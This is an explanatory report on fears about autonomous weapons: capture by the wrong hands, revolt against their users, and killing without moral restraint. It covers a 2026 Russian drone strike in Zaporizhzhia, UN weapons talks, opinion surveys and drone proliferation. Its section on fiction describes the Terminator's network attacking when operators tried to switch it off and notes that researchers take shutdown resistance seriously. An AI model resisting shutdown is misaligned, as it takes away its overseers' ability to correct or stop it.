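# Fears about autonomous weapons: capture by the wrong hands, revolt against their users, and killing without moral restraint

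## What armed machines decide for themselves, and the three fears about them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. No treaty defines the term, but the working definitions are similar. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the UN's short definition as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), uses the same three verbs.

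Armies use the word "autonomous" more loosely. Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy in law or policy, and its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A drone reported as autonomous may hunt for targets on its own, or it may only hold its course when the radio signal drops.

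Three fears recur in the debate over autonomous weapons. The first is that the wrong people will command them: armed groups that buy or copy them, enemies who hijack them, or rulers who want troops that cannot refuse an order. The second is that the weapons will turn on their users. The extreme case is a robot revolt, in which a machine acts against its users to pursue its own aim rather than because of a fault or an enemy's command. The third is that killing will no longer be limited by the moral restraint that people at least sometimes feel when they have to do it themselves.

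### Four decisions in one attack

A weapon can be partly autonomous. A single attack involves at least four decisions: what area to attack, what type of target to attack there, which individual target of that type, and when to fire. People can hand over any of these to the weapon and keep the rest. When a computer makes a "decision", it only compares the camera image with categories, such as "military truck", that its software has learned from thousands of pictures. The weapon then steers toward whatever matches.

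Familiar weapons divide the four decisions like this:

| Weapon | Area | Type of target | Individual target | Moment of firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Person who lays it | Person who lays it, crudely, by choice of fuse | Mine | Mine |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Crew | Crew and designers | Computer | Computer, unless the crew stops it |
| Loitering munition that homes on radar | Operator | Designers | Munition | Munition |
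| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Drone that guides itself on the final approach | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot gives the order, computer completes it |

The landmine shows how little intelligence a machine needs to make the decisions in the last two columns. Its pressure fuse "selects" whoever steps on it, soldier or child. An automatic naval gun selects targets in a far more elaborate way, by the speed and heading of incoming objects, but it draws far fewer objections, mostly because the crew has confined it to shooting at missiles over open water. Tight limits on area and target type can make up for a lot of freedom in the other two decisions.

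Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until there is a target to dive into, differ in how much they decide for themselves. Israel's Harpy homes in on any enemy radar it detects, without an operator choosing the radar. Russia's Lancet flies its own final dive, but an operator assigns and supervises each mission.

A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if the machine attacks unless they stop it. Neither role guarantees much control; for example, someone who clicks through a list of targets drawn up by software is still in the loop. Campaigners and many governments therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, which means control by a person who understands the system, has time to judge, can intervene, and is accountable for the result.

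In Ukraine, radio jamming has shifted decisions from pilots to drones. According to Mathrubhumi's *Nvidia powered Russian AI drones can select targets without human control*, a remotely piloted drone that loses its link may lose control or fail its mission, while an autonomous one can keep searching and attack. The first remedy was to automate only the final approach. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, which can still dive at a target the pilot has pointed it at after jamming cuts the link. This was roughly the general state of the technology in mid-2025, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target.

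Later drones decided more for themselves. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) covered Ukrainian drones that coordinated with one another and chose when to attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts who took apart Russia's V2U drone found no parts for operator control, and that observers had seen it select targets independently. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War says Ukraine's Hornet can also pick its own target once it is over Russian-held ground. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) describes a Swedish test in which the drone's software chose the target, working from a map a person had drawn. People still set the area and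 the type of target, and the machine finds the individual target.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later the New York Times reported that no pilot had been steering that drone.

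The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Its operators chose the area by programming it to fly to one particular petrol station, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), two Russian outlets that summarised the Times report. Whoever trained the software chose the type of target by teaching it to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The onboard computer chose the individual object near the end of the flight. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could delay the strike or call it off.

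The drone then missed its target, failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and blew up near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. So neither the computer nor an operator selected the three people who died, but humans put them in danger by deciding to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

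Other accounts say the drone decided more for itself. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* says the operators set only the area of the petrol station. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the drone selected the station itself. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that it "determined targets on its own". These accounts all appear to derive from the same Times report, and their differences look like the result of paraphrasing. The closest retelling, ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, agrees with Meduza and The Insider that people had programmed in a specific station. It also keeps a qualifier that others dropped, saying that the computer *probably* picked propane tanks.

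The evidence that no pilot flew the drone is fairly good. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six in which this one flew. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. These are small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Times reporters photographed two of them, and Nvidia, the manufacturer, confirmed the identification from the photographs.

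A camera, a computer and a missing antenna are not enough to show that the computer picked its own target. They would also fit a drone that matches the ground below against stored pictures and flies to a fixed point. The Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s. The code is stronger evidence. The modules had no encryption, and Ukrainian experts say they could read which classes of object the software had learned to attack. But only the Ukrainian side has described that code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed even the chip in a recovered Molniya. Meduza observes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Russia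 is probably sending out Molniyas that choose their own aim points, but it is a little less certain that this drone was one of them.

It was also not clearly the first killing of its kind. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it only the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with autonomous targeting causing *civilian* deaths. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, told reporters about a one-time test in 2024. According to Particle News' *Ukrainian maker says fully autonomous drones killed soldiers in 2024 test*, ten quadcopters went out to find and attack targets with no video link, and later reconnaissance found "a couple" of Russian soldiers dead. This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, but if it is true, Ukrainian drones had killed this way two years before the Russian one did.

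### Where the revolt story comes from

Aero Center called the drones' setting "Terminator" mode. After the July strike, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, said, "In a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie" (quoted in Staples, 2026, *The AI drone that killed on its own*). The comparison is a little misleading, because the drone carried out its users' task, though badly, while the machines in the film have abandoned theirs.

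Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are living workers that a factory assembles from artificial tissue. Employers buy them to replace people, and governments buy them as soldiers. One of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like humans, and the robots organise and kill nearly everyone. Before any robot rebels, robot soldiers have already massacred civilians in wars that human governments started. The play therefore contains the fear of armed machines in the wrong hands as well as the fear of revolt, though people tend to remember only the ending.

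Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which machines destroy their makers, and wrote about robots with built-in rules. "Runaround" (1942) sets out three: a robot may not harm a human or stand by while one comes to harm; it must obey humans unless that breaks the first rule; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The plots come from these rules having unintended effects. In "Runaround" a robot gets stuck without rebelling: a casually worded order draws it towards a dangerous pool, an unusually strong drive for self-protection pushes it away, and it runs in circles where the two balance. Asimov's rules would not work for weapons, because the first rule would stop a weapon from firing on people.

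James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) moved the revolt into the military. The United States hands control of its defences to a computer network, which comes to treat all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that the network attacked when its operators tried to switch it off. AI researchers take the idea of a machine resisting shutdown more seriously than the rest of the plot.

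### From a proposed ban to a two-year mandate

The policy debate developed around the other two fears. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. The two groups argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, had no compassion to restrain them, and would leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths. They also warned that dictators could use robot troops, which would never side with protesters.

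In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, released an open letter that warned mainly about autonomous weapons reaching the wrong hands. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories expected such weapons within years, not decades, and predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would be cheap, require no rare materials that could be controlled, and sooner or later appear on the black market. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets. Neither document's case depends on the fear of revolt.

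Diplomats took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a decision in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

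The convention's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva and ended on 21 November 2026. Its 128 parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, as Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes from the Guardian. The group will report back in 2028 and recommend either a legally binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Their decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, citing Politico, and it does not limit any weapon now in service.

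Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, arguing that humanitarian law already covers the technology. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules too. Mexico, Brazil, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium pressed hardest for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

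Bot Mutiny called this a collapse, the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward", and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it a watered-down agreement. CNA's description is the closest. Drafting an instrument is an advance on listing its possible elements, but the consensus rule still stands, so any state that refused a treaty in 2026 can refuse one again in 2028.

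### Taking a fear apart

Each of the three fears is a claim about how an armed machine could cause harm. We can check such a claim by listing every step from the machine to the harm and asking whether people have observed that step in war, have seen it only in experiments, or have only argued that it could happen.

The fear that an armed group will use autonomous weapons against civilians can come true only under several conditions. Somebody has to build a weapon that finds its own targets, and the parts or the design have to become available. The group then has to obtain them, make them work, and gain something that its existing weapons do not already provide. The Zaporizhzhia case is evidence for only the first two conditions, since Russia has probably fielded such a weapon and the computer inside it is sold openly.

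The same strike met one condition for revolt, since nobody could call the drone back after launch, but nothing about the strike suggests that the drone had an aim of its own. The strike also bears on the fear of killing without restraint, because no one was watching when the drone came down on three people. A pilot with a video feed might have turned away, or might not have. People aimed nearly all of the Russian strikes that have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians.

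Long chains deserve some suspicion. If a harm needs four independent links and each has an even chance of holding, the whole chain holds one time in sixteen, however vivid the story. But one broken link doesn't rule out the harm, because a different chain may lead to it. Whether a link holds can also change quickly. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that a drone still needed an operator to identify its target. A year later, Ukrainian investigators were reading target lists from a module in drone wreckage.

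## What surveys show about who is afraid, and of what

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about weapons that choose their own targets. The polling company YouGov matched the sample to the US population on age, race, education, party and other traits. Carpenter reports in the openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* that 55% were opposed, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed. 26% were at least somewhat in favour, and 18% were not sure.

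Opposition was highest on the far left and the far right, and among the highly educated. Troops, veterans and military families opposed the weapons more than other Americans did, and active-duty troops opposed them most. The active-duty result probably comes from very few people, because about one American adult in 200 is on active duty and a sample of 1,000 would normally include around five.

Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words, and had sorted about half of the comments when she wrote. Opponents most often wrote that a machine cannot judge a situation as well as a person can. Many mentioned accountability, empathy or machine error, and a good number called the idea frightening or repulsive. One active-duty respondent wrote, "Humans are the moral check on military actions." Supporters mostly wanted to keep American troops out of danger. The loss of human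 restraint comes up repeatedly in the comments she quotes. One person worries about "corrupt or dangerous people" getting hold of good ideas, and one mentions "the terminator in real life".

She also tested whether the campaigners' vocabulary affected the answers. Half of the sample read about "weapons" in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question, about the campaign for a ban, used the phrase "killer robots" for half of the sample. Neither difference in wording changed the answers by more than the margin of error. The campaign had the support of 53%.

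### Why the law cares what people think

Carpenter was testing a legal argument that Human Rights Watch made in *Losing Humanity*. Since no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, it argued, states should take into account how many people find them unacceptable. The argument relies on the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of general principles of international law, which come from established practice, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". The 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions contain a similar clause.

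Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a strong reading, a weapon could be unlawful because the public conscience rejects it. On a weak reading, the clause only means that an act isn't lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. The clause also gives no method for measuring the public conscience, and opinion polls are only one possible method.

An American sample is too narrow if the conscience in question is humanity's. The polling company Ipsos has asked about autonomous weapons in many countries. Opposition rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in 2018, according to Amnesty International (2019), but the figures are not strictly comparable because only the 2018 poll included Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands (Human Rights Watch, *Poll Shows Strong Opposition Killer Robots*, 2019). In December 2020, Ipsos polled 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots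 and found 62% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong*, 2021).

These averages hide large differences between countries. In the 2018 poll of 18,795 people, Indians favoured the weapons by 50% to 37% and Israelis split evenly, with 41% on each side, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In China 60% were opposed, more than in the United States (52%) or Britain (54%). Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* found that support also varied by age, from 41% among Americans under 35 to 28% among those aged 50 to 64.

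### How firm is the opposition?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that these opinions would shift if people were given reasons to want the weapons. In 2016 he repeated a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar result: 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Support was higher among other respondents who read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, or that rivals were developing them. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violate the public conscience.

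Carpenter replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favour the weapons, and none in which they slaughtered civilians or turned on their users. She compared his method to asking people whether they support torture after telling them that a bomb is about to go off and that torture works. More people say yes to that question, but they may still have a moral objection to torture. In her view, conscience is what holds people back when crossing a moral line would be useful, so a survey of how far usefulness can sway them doesn't measure conscience.

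Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and he had left out the worst scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people start out opposed. He also said that unprompted questions have problems, because most people have hardly thought about autonomous weapons, and someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons that have nothing to do with autonomy.

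Carpenter and Horowitz were mostly answering different questions. Carpenter measured how people react when they first hear of autonomous weapons, while Horowitz measured what a government might persuade them to accept. Horowitz's result is more relevant to whether public opinion will stop these weapons during a war, because governments at war give the public the reasons he put into his scenarios.

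### Whether films cause the fear

People who favour autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of exploiting *The Terminator*. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a 2018 paper, which they summarise in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

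Asking the film questions first made no significant difference in the sample as a whole, and neither did using the phrase "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was even stronger when the film questions came first. Few people mentioned fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

The correlation with heavy viewing can't show that films cause the fear, because people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence, since Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but it appeared only in a small group. Nearly every American adult in 2018 had at least heard of the Terminator, so the experiment could test only the effect of a reminder, not the effect of growing up with the story. The experiment does count against the claim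 that campaigners frighten people merely by using the imagery.

### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tried to separate three worries that might explain opposition to autonomous weapons: that the weapons make more mistakes, that nobody is held accountable for those mistakes, and that death by algorithm is an affront to human dignity.

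In June 2022, researchers gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone with a remote pilot or one that picks its target itself. Everyone read that civilians might die by mistake. The researchers randomly divided the sample into five groups. The control group learned nothing more. The second group read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. The third read the same and was also assured that officers would answer for unlawful deaths. The fourth read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to make that mistake, and the fifth read that it was much more likely.

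Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The paper gives the other results as odds ratios, so the percentages that follow are estimates. When the risk was equal, the share was about 13%. It rose to about 60% when the autonomous drone was somewhat safer for civilians. Making it much safer added little, and roughly a third of respondents still wanted the pilot.

A separate sample of 300 Americans read the control group's story and guessed the risk of hitting the wrong people. On average they put it at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Much of the aversion therefore seems to come from a belief that the machine makes more mistakes. But even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the pilot.

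The assurance about accountable officers had no detectable effect. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. People seem to accept the accountability argument when a pollster offers it, but few think of it themselves. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. When Ipsos asked opponents about their concerns in 2020, about 53% agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable.

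Concern about dignity was a little more closely related to people's choices. A month later, 836 of the original respondents answered questions about dignity, including one about a machine that would carry out executions in prisons. Those who cared more about dignity were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, but this link disappeared in the groups where the autonomous drone was safer for civilians. In the sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two deaths, though 41% thought that killing by computer was less ethical. Some respondents simply felt that a human should do the killing, and none of them used the word "dignity".

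The story gave respondents a reliable error rate for both weapons, which no commander has. It also used terrorists as the enemy, which might have made people more permissive. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested whether the type of enemy mattered in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether respondents read about a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of misidentifying targets shifted opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

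In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) explain why these findings do not prove that the moral objection is shallow. They ask whether someone holds an attitude as a moral conviction, and separately whether it concerns what the weapon is or what it does, which gives four kinds of reasoning. Someone who believes that a machine must never decide to kill will keep believing it however accurate the machine becomes. Someone else may feel just as strongly about protecting civilians, and therefore accept a weapon that kills fewer of them. The other two kinds involve no moral conviction. Someone might feel uneasy about armed machines as such, or just doubt that they work.

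In two large US surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but that opponents had different reasons and some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians. The people who switched to the safer drone in the 2023 experiment may therefore have done so for moral reasons. The one-third who stayed with the pilot probably include those who object regardless of outcomes, along with some who didn't believe the numbers.

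### Nine countries and six uses of military AI

These studies all ask only about autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) also covers other military uses of AI. It reports an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which Ipsos ran between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In the three that do not involve killing, AI finds supply routes in satellite images, recommends evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, it identifies targets for future air strikes, suggests attacks during combat, or runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

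That last system was the least popular use in every country. The table shows its ratings alongside those for two of the milder uses. It also shows how strongly people agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

| Country | Finds supply routes | Identifies air-strike targets | Destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide |
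|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so only British respondents opposed the autonomous system on average. Yet they agreed almost as strongly as respondents in any other country that machines should never make such decisions. The answers in the last two columns are hard to reconcile in every country. The wording may explain part of this, since the item describes a *defence* system and enemy "units", which could be vehicles or drones. People may also endorse a principle more readily than they apply it.

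The averages also leave out everyone who chose "cannot assess", from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who rated none of the six uses were more often women, older or less educated, and they tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy, so true support is probably a little lower than the table suggests. Comparisons between countries are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country.

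Jungherr and colleagues then examined which attitudes were associated with support for all six uses combined. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest association. A person one point higher on that scale was 0.45 points more supportive, with the other attitudes, age, sex and education held constant. Each point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, went with 0.17 points more support. Principled objection to lethal autonomy had almost no association with combined support (−0.01), but each point of objection went with 0.13 points less support for the autonomous system alone. People who object to lethal autonomy on principle do not seem to extend that objection to uses such as satellite analysis or evacuation routes.

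People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Support was 0.10 points higher for each additional point of perceived risk, and 0.15 points higher for the autonomous system alone. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may reason, as states do in an arms race, that if AI is dangerous and adversaries will have it, their own side needs it too. Or people who know a lot about AI may see it as powerful enough to do both harm and good. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right.

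Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings to almost everything. That could also explain the surprising finding that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive. The researchers removed some careless respondents who gave the same answer down a whole list, but that check would miss people with a milder tendency to agree. The differences between countries don't support the arms-race explanation either. China had the lowest average perception of risk and the highest support, while Britain had the second-highest perception of risk and the lowest support. The link between perceived risk and support is too small to base a theory of public opinion on, but it does show that fear of AI doesn't automatically produce opposition to arming it.

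The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or, in the earlier Ipsos poll, viewed them more favorably. Distrust of Russia was associated with slightly more support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. If a nearby threat increases support, Ukrainians may well be more supportive than any of the nine publics in the study.

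### Whether anyone has measured fear of revolt

Specialists have been surveyed less often than the public. In a 2021 paper, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that most of the machine-learning researchers they surveyed opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics. Opposition to the work doesn't show whether they expect such weapons to fail or rebel. Carpenter's survey had few active-duty respondents, so its evidence about serving officers is suggestive at best.

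None of these surveys isolates the fear that an armed machine will turn on its users for reasons of its own. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 42% of opponents worried about technical malfunctions, but a malfunction involves no aim on the machine's part. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence, and average agreement ran from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France. That question is about AI in general, so someone could agree with it while thinking of engineered viruses or a financial collapse instead of weapons.

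Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, came closest to measuring fear of a revolt. They surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23, and treated "uprising", in which a hostile superintelligence overthrows its creators, as a separate story from, for example, the hopeful one in which smarter weapons protect the people who made them. Stories from English-language popular culture were familiar in all four countries, with some variations, and India and Japan had distinct ones as well, but people can know a story without expecting it to happen. The study was designed to interpret how people imagine armed AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many people in each country fear a revolt.

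Even a perfect survey of people's fear of a revolt could not measure how likely one is. The 300 Americans who put the autonomous drone's risk of error at 55% had no test results to go on, because the drone existed only in a story. Their guesses help explain why they wanted a pilot, but only testing could establish how often such a drone would hit the wrong people.

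## How autonomous weapons spread to armed groups and smaller states

The fear that autonomous weapons will reach the wrong hands is a prediction about proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more states and to non-state groups. The predicted spread has four steps: a state fields the weapon; the weapon, its parts, its software or the skill to use it spreads beyond that state; a group learns to use it; and the group attacks. Remotely piloted drones have already gone through all four steps, so their record is the best available guide to what autonomous ones might do.

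### How weapons leave the state that built them

Autonomous weapons first spread through sales. Since the 1990s, Israel has exported the Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars and chooses its own individual targets. Buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The Harpy is of little use to gangs, whose enemies rarely operate radars.

Smaller states also get weapons from allies. In Libya in 2020, forces of the internationally recognised government used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that the weapon's programming allowed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that anyone had used the weapon this way or that it had killed anyone. Other small states are developing their own software, as in the Swedish test that Amir describes.

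States also supply drones to armed groups. Iran has given drones and drone designs to the Houthis, the movement that controls most of northern Yemen. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reporting that Ukraine sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role in the overthrow, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

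Armies also copy the weapons they capture. The United States took apart an Iranian Shahed attack drone and fielded its own version, called LUCAS, in the Middle East. Kempkey and colleagues relay a concern that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Software can be copied without capturing a drone. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, describes a Russian espionage operation that stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers then spent several days working out the product's design.

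The civilian market is the easiest route, because a group can buy a camera drone in a shop and arm it without help from any army. Latin Times reports that Mexico's defence ministry says cartels like drones because they are hard to detect, fairly cheap, precise and lightly regulated.

Buying a drone does not teach a group how to use it against people who are trying to stop it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that groups learn this in war zones. Their main example is a report that people linked to Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones. Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating the allegation in 2025. Groups also develop methods themselves. According to War on the Rocks, Colombian traffickers have developed underwater drones that draw more on the region's own smuggling than on the war in Ukraine.

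### Why export controls have a weak grip on drones

The open letter says that autonomous weapons are cheap and that their materials are easy to obtain. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign web page, adds that they are safe to transport and hard to detect. A comparison with nuclear and chemical arms mostly supports these claims.

| | Nuclear weapon | Chemical weapon | Small autonomous drone |
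|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Billions of dollars for a state programme | Much less, but safe production and delivery take a skilled organisation | Hundreds to thousands of dollars each |
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some closely regulated chemicals, many others with ordinary industrial uses | None in the electronics; explosives are regulated |
| Signs an inspector could find | Large plants, radiation | Purchases of certain chemicals, traces at the site | Almost none before someone arms it |

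Governments can limit who gets nuclear weapons by guarding the material needed to make them. The US National Academies concluded, in a report that Kempkey and colleagues cite, that terrorists could carry out a nuclear attack only if a state helped them, lost control of its material or collapsed. Chemical weapons are harder to restrict. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin without a state's help and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but even with trained chemists and a great deal of money it killed fewer people than many bombings have. The explosive charge is the only part of a drone that governments could restrict in a similar way. It is also somewhat dangerous to transport, but armed groups have long been able to get explosives.

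Export controls require a company to get a licence before it ships listed goods abroad. They work best when few companies make the item, it has few innocent uses, and a buyer needs a lot of it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states, is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whereas a small quadcopter carries a few kilograms for a few kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia but not China, covers a wider range of arms and of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each member decides for itself what to license.

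Small computers that recognise objects fail all three conditions. Factories, farms and universities buy them, and a customs officer cannot tell whether a particular one will sort fruit or guide a bomb. Manufacturers usually lose track of them once the first buyer resells them. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not on sale in Russia but available through resale markets.

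Anthropic describes one such diversion, in which a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods. One order was for German-made magnetic sensors, supposedly for biomedical work. The manager's briefings called the arrangement a way around European trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to catch because each request for a quote or a tender document looks mundane. The method would work equally well for drone computers, which were not among these goods.

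Controls still raise prices and cause delays, but this matters much less to a gang that wants twenty drones than to a country that wants a hundred thousand. Controls have even less effect on software, which can cross a border without going through customs. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but several of the Russian users in its report connected through servers in other countries.

### What armed groups have done with piloted drones

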